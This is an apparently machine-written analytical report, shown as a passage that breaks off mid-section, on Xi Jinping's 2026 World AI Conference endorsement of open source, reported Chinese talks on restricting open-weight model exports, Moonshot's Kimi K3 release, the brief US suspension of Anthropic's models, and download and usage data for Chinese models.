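# Xi Jinping's endorsement of open-source AI at the 2026 World AI Conference

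## What Xi said about open source, and what China had said before

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. He recommended, among other things, that they encourage open source. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest AI models that outsiders can download and run, and press reports earlier that month had described talks in Beijing about limiting foreign access to the best of them. Analysts therefore read Xi's few words on open source as possible evidence of what Beijing would do next, though Chinese officials had been using the same phrase for nine years.

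The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a trade fair with a diplomatic meeting attached. Shanghai first hosted it in 2018, according to China Information News (2026), a newspaper under the national statistics bureau. It is a state event, and Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025) listed ten official organisers for the 2025 edition, including the foreign ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator. The ninth edition ran from 17 to 20 July 2026. State media put attendance at more than 1,100 companies and 1,400 guests, according to Ng and Chan's Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did the UN secretary-general, António Guterres.

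*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) noted that Xi had never attended the conference in person before; the premier, Li Qiang, had given the opening speech the previous year. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that Xi's fullest remarks on AI had until then come at study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries of those. The Shanghai speech is available in full, in Chinese and in official English, which matters more than his attendance to anyone trying to work out what he thinks.

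### Open source, open weights and closed models

Open-source software has code that anyone may use, change and share. For example, an engineer at any company can rewrite a slow part of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, and share the improved version.

AI models fit this idea badly, because most of what makes a model useful isn't code. Training produces weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. If the developer puts the weights online for download, the model is called open-weight. A hospital could download one, train it further on its own records and run it on its own machines, without patient data leaving the building. But the hospital might be unable to find out what the model was originally trained on, because the developer may keep the training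 data and code private.

A closed model runs only on servers belonging to its developer or a partner. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two of the leading American models in July 2026, were closed. The same hospital could use either one through a chat page or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. But the hospital would have to send its data out, and it would lose access if the provider withdrew the model.

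Chinese officials usually use "open source" (*kaiyuan*, 开源) loosely for models with downloadable weights, and sometimes for models whose weights are not yet downloadable. Much of the foreign press does the same. Xi did not define the term in Shanghai.

### The speech

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where a group of young scholars first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence. He then asked questions including how people should get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He answered with four "observations" addressed to all countries.

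Xi's first point was about openness and growth. He described AI as a new engine of the world economy and said it was moving from the digital world into the physical one. He said countries should "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then turned to industrial policy: upgrading traditional industries, growing new ones and planning for future ones.

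That sentence, fifteen words long in English, is all Xi said about open source in a speech of roughly 1,300 words. He named no company or model and did not mention weights or licences. He recommended openness on economic grounds, as a way to get more innovation and wider use of AI, and did not present it as a safety measure or a right.

Xi's second observation concerned risk. He said AI should be "secure and controllable" and a trusted tool for humanity. He asked governments to take both "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He did not say how such controls would apply to a model that anyone can download. At the end of the same paragraph, he said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one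 country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan described this as a longstanding Chinese objection, and placed it in the context of the American-led restrictions that have cut China off from some advanced technology.

Xi's third observation was that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. In the fourth, he called for global governance with an important role for the United Nations, and for help to poorer countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

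He spoke about China itself only after this. He said that the core industries of its "smart economy" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, listed Chinese diplomatic initiatives on AI, welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led intergovernmental body, and announced training places and other help for developing countries. He did not mention open source in this part of the speech. Xi recommended open source to every country but made no commitment about it on China's behalf, unless one counts his general closing assurance that China is "ready to be more open".

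Near the end he returned to the subject of control, saying that with AI advancing so fast, governments must make oversight precise and effective and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati, in the DigiChina collection, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised the risk at a Politburo study session in January, but in relation to future technologies in general.

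The official English translation follows the Chinese closely, but it makes open source more prominent by splitting one sentence into three. In the Chinese, Xi's phrase 鼓励开源开放、合作共享 (literally "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing") takes up ten characters of that eighty-character sentence, which goes on to cover innovation, applications and industrial upgrading.

In the passage about China, Xi said that the country 坚持发展和安全并重, meaning that it insists on giving equal weight to development and security. The official English version also changes this balance: China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", with no mention of giving development equal weight. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so "secure and controllable" can refer to a reliable product, a defended network or a protected state.

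The closing passage is a little stronger in Chinese. There Xi said that the faster the technology develops, the more precisely governments must judge how much to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve the safeguards against loss of control. The English version mentions the speed of development only as background to these duties.

*Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a short summary by the state news agency Xinhua, covered the details of the first observation in one sentence, which kept the open-source phrase. The summary left out the closing words on loss of control but kept the second observation's demand for human control.

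### What Chinese officials had said before

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, called the passage a reiteration, and the record bears that out. A national action plan from 2016, in CSET's translation, *"Internet +" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, already included support for "open-source software and hardware platforms and ecosystems". (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

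The phrase goes back at least to July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the strategy that set the country's AI goals up to 2030. DigiChina's translation of the strategy, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), gives its four basic principles as "Technology-Led", "Systems Layout", "Market-Dominant" and "Open-Source and Open". In the State Council's Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the last principle is 开源开放, the same four characters Xi used in Shanghai.

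The same characters referred to rather different things in 2017. No Chinese company then had a large language model to release. The State Council wanted companies, universities, research institutes and users to create and share together, and it wanted open-source software platforms for machine learning, some of them built by leading firms. In the paragraph on openness, it even called for military and civilian researchers to apply each other's results and share resources. At the end of that paragraph, it called for taking part in global research and governance. But this was mostly openness inside a national innovation system, as a way to catch up. In the same plan, the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

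The language of control is just as old. The 2017 plan aims to ensure that AI develops in a way that is 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), and Xi repeated those exact words in 2026. The Shanghai speech was therefore not the first to pair openness with control, and neither element by itself is evidence that policy had changed.

In August 2019 the science ministry followed up with guidance on building "open innovation platforms" for AI, available in English as CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019). On 18 October 2023 Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the initiative includes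 a call for countries to work together to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". This is more definite than anything in the 2026 speech because it at least describes a result, while the speech's word "encourage" leaves each government to decide what to open and how far. Xi mentioned the initiative in Shanghai but did not repeat its open-source clause.

Premier Li Qiang went further on China's own behalf at WAIC in July 2025, saying that China "actively promotes open source development" and was willing to work with other countries to intensify open-source initiatives, according to Cao's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). His reason was that AI would become "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises" if countries resorted to technological monopolies and controls, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI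 development, security* (2025). Huanqiu reported that the organisers released an initiative on international open-source cooperation at the same event.

Another document from that conference, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, shows how Chinese officials hedge the idea when they go into detail. The plan, which Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published in English, supports cross-border open-source communities and the sharing of technical documents and interfaces. It also calls for compliance systems and safety standards for those communities, and it limits the free flow of technical resources to "non-sensitive" ones without defining "sensitive". A government could later hold back its strongest models without contradicting the text.

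In the part of his Shanghai speech about China's development, Xi cited both AI Plus (the national drive to spread AI through the economy) and the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). He did not connect either programme with open source. In a review of its work in 2025, however, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission listed a city plan for strengthening the open-source system alongside its measures to carry out AI Plus.

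Xi's sentence commits China to less than Li's earlier statement did. It is notable because of Xi's rank and because he spoke shortly after the reports of possible restrictions and one day after a Chinese company announced the largest open model yet.

### Kimi K3

That company was Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, and the model was Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or roughly that many weights. V4 Pro, from the better-known Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion, according to Ng and Chan. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, but reported that it consistently beat the other models the company had tested.

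Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on 16 July that Kimi K3 launched just before a conference at which people expected Xi to set out Beijing's AI priorities. DigiChina's editors called the release "seemingly coordinated". On 17 July, the day of the speech, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4%, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that K3 had added to a selloff in technology stocks.

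None of these accounts contains evidence that officials chose the date. Moonshot had a commercial reason to choose it, since the company had a booth at the conference and WAIC is where Chinese firms show new products. Huanqiu counted more than 100 global or Chinese debuts at the 2025 conference. Coordination is possible, but the timing alone is weak evidence for it.

When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, it offered the model only through its own apps and API, and promised the weights by 27 July. Until then, as Axios noted, developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. So the most talked-about Chinese "open" model was in practice still closed when Xi recommended open source in Shanghai. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), a notice dated 18 July, describes K3 as "currently" the largest open-source model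 in the world, nine days before anyone could download it.

As promised, Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It also published a technical report and some of its training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). K3 consists of 896 specialised sub-networks ("experts") and effectively uses 16 of them at a time, which saves computation, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Moonshot recommends running it on clusters of 64 or more AI chips, so a university or mid-sized company that downloads K3 may still need to rent machines to run it.

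The licence sets limits as well. Under the terms in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the model's download page, anyone may use, modify, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, with exceptions for large businesses:

- A company that sells access to language models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
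- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to customers who reach K3 through Moonshot or its certified partners. The first condition is new. When Moonshot released K3's predecessor, K2, in July 2025, it used the MIT licence, a standard and very permissive open-source licence, and added only the display rule. Lv described K3's terms as a modified MIT licence too, but Willison noticed that Moonshot had dropped that label. Willison also credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials. "Open weight" is the accurate term, because a licence that requires some businesses to negotiate first does not let everyone use the software freely.

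The restriction affects the cloud companies that could otherwise host K3 and undercut its maker, Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, seven providers were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output.

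## Why observers expected Beijing to restrict open models

On the day of Xi's speech, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let a company release a model as capable as Kimi K3 with open weights (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traced predictions of a clampdown back to January 2025, when DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model and observers began to say that China's government would eventually force its companies to stop releasing weights. The companies kept releasing them. The prediction gained some support in July 2026, when two news organisations described talks between officials and developers about restricting open models.

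### The Reuters report of 7 July

Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese authorities had held meetings with top technology companies over the previous month about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees export rules, led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. The companies present included Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, which makes Doubao; and the startup Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes the GLM series. All three have both closed and open-weight models.

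Reuters relied on three people familiar with the discussions, none of them authorised to speak to the press. They did not all vouch for everything:

- All three said that the meetings had taken place and had dealt with overseas access to the most advanced models.
- Two said that the participants had discussed limits on closed models and on "more open versions" alike.
- Two said that the scope was still under discussion, and that limits might apply only to future models.
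- One said that officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.
- The same person said that officials had raised the possibility of new limits on who may fund Chinese AI startups.

The claim about open models comes from two anonymous sources, and the claim about national-security penalties comes from one. The penalties would also have little direct effect on open models, because a company that posts its own weights isn't leaking them unless the government has already forbidden the posting.

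None of the three companies answered Reuters' questions, nor did MOFCOM or the planning agency, so the story has no official confirmation. Reuters could not find out how the restrictions might work, and said it was unclear when "or even if" they would come into force.

Reuters cited a roundtable of legal experts in May, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, as a hint of what a scheme might look like. Cheung and Wang attributed the proposal there to Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, who wanted three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. "Strategic and frontier" technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology relevant to national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only within strict limits.

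Chen's top tier would end open release of the best models if regulators defined it broadly enough. But Chen was an academic speaking at a court's roundtable, and none of Reuters' sources said that MOFCOM had taken up the idea. Within two days, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, nonetheless presented light licensing for weaker models and heavier monitoring for stronger ones as part of the controls under discussion at the ministry. His brief, *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), also credited Reuters with reporting that the ministry wanted harsher penalties for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, but the Reuters story doesn't mention distillation.

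Others were more cautious. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, wrote on 8 July only that Beijing "appears to be edging toward" restrictions. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought China might be considering "selective openness", under which good-enough models would stay open and the most advanced would not. This was consistent with the account of Reuters' sources, who had spoken only of the most advanced models.

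### The Financial Times report of 21 July

Four days after Xi's speech, the Financial Times reported that the consultations were still going on. Its headline, as given in a Hoover Institution reading list, was about keeping Western buyers away from China's technologies and "star start-ups". Open models were only one part of the story. Reuters summarised the report the same day in *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026), published by The Express Tribune.

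The newspaper, citing two people involved in the discussions, reported that regulators led by MOFCOM were asking AI and chip companies how to stop the West from acquiring advanced Chinese technology and leading startups. MOFCOM had spoken with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting both the transfer of important training data abroad and foreign users' ability to download model weights. It had also asked about stopping overseas chipmakers such as Qualcomm and TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Chinese companies.

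The new measures could go into the next revision of China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. The Financial Times was more specific than Reuters had been two weeks earlier. Reuters's term "overseas access" could mean any use of a Chinese model from abroad, while the limit on downloads reported by the Financial Times would cover only the weights. Under that limit, a foreign bank could still send requests to a Chinese model through its developer's API, but it could no longer download a copy to its own machines.

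Export licences are poorly suited to open releases because they usually concern a known recipient, while anyone can download a file from Hugging Face. Even the milder "restricted" category could therefore end open release of the models it covered, unless the ministry were willing to license the act of publication or developers found a way to serve only Chinese users.

The regulators were still weighing comments from industry before making a final decision, according to the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and MOFCOM and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The two stories agree on the ministry and the three AI companies involved, and that open weights were under discussion. The consultations were therefore quite likely real, though the two newsrooms may have shared some sources. The stories are much weaker evidence of what the ministry would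 decide.

The research firm Trivium China titled its 22 July 2026 note *China is still mulling model controls*, so at least one close follower of Chinese policy did not think Xi's speech had settled the question.

### The American example

Many commentators thought Beijing was reacting to Washington. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model in April and limited it to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Fable 5 was the public version, with added safeguards.

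The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. The risk-analysis firm RANE traced the decision to a report from Amazon that researchers had bypassed the guardrails of Mythos 5.

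According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was also legally novel in two ways: the department claimed jurisdiction over an AI model, and it treated giving someone access to a model as an export.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then agreed to stronger cybersecurity safeguards and closer cooperation with the government, according to MeriTalk. Fable 5 became publicly available again, but Mythos was still limited to some "trusted" American organisations when Reuters published its story on the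 Chinese talks a week later. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (8 July 2026) concluded that Beijing wanted "a similar function". It said China had no standard procedure for a regulator to block a model before release or decide who may use it. Webster had no doubt that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". A phone call from an official would probably have been enough to stop K3, but improvised calls are a poor way to manage dozens of releases a year, and export rules would give the ministry a more regular procedure.

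The American episode is an ambiguous precedent, though. A Chinese official could take it as proof that a government can and should control frontier models, but could also notice that the full ban lasted less than three weeks and annoyed many customers.

### Cyberattacks and lost know-how

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos might exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, had said publicly that China needed its own Mythos.

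By itself, this is a reason to build such a model but has no bearing on whether to publish it. The argument for closure concerns the risks if a Chinese company succeeds and puts the weights online. Trivium China described two such risks. American attackers without access to the best American models could use the Chinese one against China, or someone could use it against a third country, whose government would then blame Beijing for acting irresponsibly. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open-weight models approached the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

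Some observers believed that this point had almost arrived. Shen reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank in the global top three on leading benchmarks, and that users praised it as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for daily coding work. RANE called GLM-5.2 "almost as proficient" as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, which would mean that the dangerous release had already happened. But a high rank on general benchmarks does not establish that, and according to Webster, a later analysis by the American and British governments found that recent top Chinese models were significantly behind the leading American ones in offensive cyber ability.

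There is better public evidence that Beijing feared losing know-how, because it had already acted on that concern. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China. In early June the authorities issued sweeping rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Reuters, again citing anonymous sources, reported that China had also opened investigations in 2026 into whether Manus and other AI startups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law.

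These measures show a government trying to keep companies, money and expertise at home, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat model weights. An American buyer of Manus gets its engineers and their expertise, while someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets a finished model and can only partly work out how Z.ai made it. Of the subjects in the Financial Times report, training data, chip designs and acquisitions would all carry know-how abroad, but model weights would carry less of it.

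An older theory was that Beijing might restrict open models to stop dissidents from using them to get around censorship and organise against the Communist Party. Webster thought this concern was unlikely to prompt restrictions. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China must use platforms that verify identities and monitor users, even if an AI model wrote the message.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

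The American example also shows why open models are harder to regulate. When Anthropic received its order, it could disable both models, and it could turn them back on when the government reversed its decision. Z.ai could not do this with GLM-5.2, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep, copy, alter and share them. Those copies would still work even if Z.ai deleted its own from Hugging Face.

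Cheung and Wang added that neither the developer nor the regulator can track the files once people have modified and shared them. Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, raised this worry at the roundtable in May. Gu did not oppose open weights, and at the same event described them as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

Controls can therefore apply only to models that have not been released, which matches what two of Reuters' sources said about the scope of the talks. Officials can wait for evidence of harm before restricting a closed model, but they have to decide whether to restrict an open one before its release, when they know least about what people will do with it. Chinese open models were improving every month in July 2026, so a ministry that expected to want limits eventually had a good reason to prepare them immediately. Observers could expect restrictions for this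 reason even if no official had turned against open source.

A senior engineer at Z.ai played down the security concern, telling Cheung and Wang on 17 July that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because few actors have the computing power to run them on a scale that could threaten China's security, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This argument addresses the threat from a hostile state better than the threat from criminals, who can rent machines or pay a company that hosts such models. Webster argued that Beijing could also afford to wait because China's leading open models were, by the common estimate in Silicon Valley, about six months behind the best American ones. Officials could therefore expect to see new dangers appear in the United States first and still have time to block the next Chinese release.

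### Objections at the time

The plainest objection to restrictions was that China had a lot to lose. Analysts at Trivium China said Chinese models were gaining users worldwide because they were cheap and good enough for many low-risk tasks. They warned that cutting off all new releases "could tank China's global competitiveness". Semafor noted that Beijing was promoting open models to lower-income countries as a tool for development, in contrast to more expensive and restrictive American products, and that limits could undermine this pitch. Limits could also raise costs for the many American businesses that had come to depend on cheap Chinese AI.

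Parts of the Chinese government were clearly proud of this reach. On 20 July, the day before the Financial Times story, an industry ministry official announced that cumulative global downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Download totals are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times. Still, it would have been awkward for another ministry to stop the downloads while this one was celebrating them.

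The American controls had also created an opportunity for China. Burnham argued that Washington's abrupt policy changes had driven more American companies to Chinese models. A company that can download a model does not have to worry that a government will switch it off, but Beijing would weaken that advantage if it showed that it might withhold the next version.

A ban on foreign downloads could in theory protect developers' API sales. But Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in a 2025 interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that publishing a model makes its developer famous, and that some of the people who hear of it become paying customers. Li also said that a Chinese company that is not open cannot get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Keeping models closed might still help a developer that is already well known, since no rival could then host its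 model more cheaply. Moonshot's licence for K3 restricts large hosting companies, which suggests that this competition was a real concern.

Z.ai's cofounder Tang Jie appears to have argued internally for openness. *Zhipu Founder Advocates for Open Frontier AI* (2026), from the news page of the digital-wallet company Cobo, describes an internal memo in which Tang argued that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and that real safety comes from wide participation and oversight. A vendor's news page is weak evidence for a private memo, but if the account is accurate, a cofounder of one of the companies that MOFCOM was consulting disagreed with the direction of the talks.

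Finally, the talks might have come to nothing. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found evidence only of reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a legal roundtable, with no published rule. It advised businesses to keep a backup provider and to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would be released worldwide at the same time with downloadable weights. It expected the earliest real signal to come from how the big Chinese developers released their next models. Moonshot published the weights of K3 on 27 July, six days after the Financial Times story.

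## The reading that Xi recommitted China to open models for strategic gain

Trivium China had described Beijing on 22 July as still considering controls, but it took Xi's speech as a sign that open releases would continue. In its weekly recap of 25 July, *Regulating open source* (2026), Kendra Schaefer wrote that Xi's words on open source had "attracted the most attention", and read them as renewing an existing commitment and as meaning that China "isn't going to walk away from open source". Schaefer also suggested a strategic motive, arguing that the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to bring other countries onto China's AI stack, meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together and tie users to their suppliers.

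In the DigiChina collection, Schaefer described the aim more bluntly, as "global dependency on the Chinese stack", but was more cautious about how long the policy will last, writing that China "isn't ready to walk away from open source just yet". In both places, Schaefer also expected tighter rules on what developers may release.

Schaefer inferred the strategic motive, since Xi did not mention users or dependence. The commitment that Schaefer saw Xi reaffirm comes from earlier statements, such as Li Qiang's in 2025, not from the speech. Still, the inference is reasonable, because a leader who meant to end open releases within weeks would have had little reason to recommend them to foreign heads of government.

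Schaefer did not explain how free downloads turn into dependence. The usual argument is that free models attract users who build products on them, and that some of these users then buy Chinese cloud services, chips or support. There is plenty of evidence that Chinese models attract users, but very little that those users later buy anything else from China.

### Free models have won many users

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

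A "download" here is any request for a model's files, so repeated automated requests inflate the count. The count can also understate use, since a bank that copies a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one download. Lambert and Brand could not count downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. They found that about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

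Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or more than four-fifths. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. China's lead in downloads is therefore mostly a lead in small Qwen models, and is weak evidence about large models like Kimi K3.

In July, China's industry ministry announced a figure of 10 billion downloads, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's count. Their count stopped in March and covered only leading language models on one site, which may explain part of the difference.

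OpenRouter publishes figures on use instead of downloads. Its customers sent 210 trillion tokens through it in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of all traffic. The other three, all American, handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

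*Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026), a German-language article for the state portal China.org.cn, presented the same data as a growing Chinese lead. But Yicai reported that the Chinese models' volume had fallen 6.7% that week, while the American models' had risen almost 30%. More than half of the Chinese volume came from one cheap DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017.

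Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of users. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) estimated that software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, accounted for 79% of tokens in November. An agent sends its earlier work back to the model at each step, which makes its requests long. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agent conversations also averaged 112 turns, against 6, so one can use as many tokens as several hundred ordinary chats. Developers tend to choose cheap models for agents, and many cheap models are Chinese.

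OpenRouter's data leave out most of the market. Yicai noted that they exclude developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. Consumer apps account for most of ChatGPT's use, while only open-weight models can be run on companies' own machines. Nobody knows how far these omissions cancel out.

Surveys of firms are even less informative. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The 79% includes users of open models from every country, so it is only an upper limit on the share using Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, wrote in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that most American AI startups "seem to be" using Chinese open weights somewhere in their products. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital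 firm, roughly estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. The evidence for larger companies is mostly anecdotal. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service, and Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported in August that more enterprises were becoming receptive to Chinese models.

### Users build on Chinese models, but they can leave

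Developers who adapt an open model often upload the result to Hugging Face and name the model they started from. Lambert and Brand used these labels to count new derivatives. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of them in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, almost all of those from Qwen. The count excludes what companies build and keep private, which probably includes most commercial products.

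This is evidence that people build on Chinese models, but the same data suggest that they aren't stuck with them. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives at their peak in early 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Llama models also handled 37% of the traffic to leading open models on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later none was in the top ten.

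So developers have changed their preferred supplier twice in about three years. Switching is fairly easy because most models accept and return text, and services such as OpenRouter let a customer change models by editing one line of code. A company that has retrained a model on its own records and tested it for months will find it harder to switch. Even so, Meta lost the kind of lead that Alibaba has now.

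### Few signs that users buy the rest of the stack

An American startup can download a Chinese model, rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company and pay nothing to anyone in China. Moonshot is trying to recover some of that money through its licence terms for large hosting companies.

Heavy use on OpenRouter can bring in little revenue. Open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models, most of them American, still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending. Chinese models do win some of the better-paid work. In writing software, the largest category of spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to Chen.

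China's position is weaker in finished applications, where much of the profit is. A RAND study found that American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. These figures are up to a year old and count only website visits, so they miss the use of Chinese models inside other companies' products.

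Some foreign customers have surely started with a free Chinese model and then bought Chinese cloud services or chips, but none of these sources gives a number, and there is no public basis for one.

Developers and countries could come to depend on Chinese models without buying anything. Luong warned Congress that if most developers start from Qwen, Alibaba's choices about data formats and model design become everyone's defaults. Beijing could also withhold the next version from countries that had come to rely on Chinese models.

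Luong also wrote that China has a long record of using open technology to create dependence abroad, but the paper's examples show little of this. They include Red Flag Linux, a government-funded replacement for Microsoft Windows from the early 2000s, and Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the code-sharing site GitHub. Both were mainly ways for China to reduce its own dependence on American products.

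### The two loops

Luong's main argument is that China gains from open models because wide use makes them better, even if foreigners buy nothing. The paper describes two feedback loops through which this happens.

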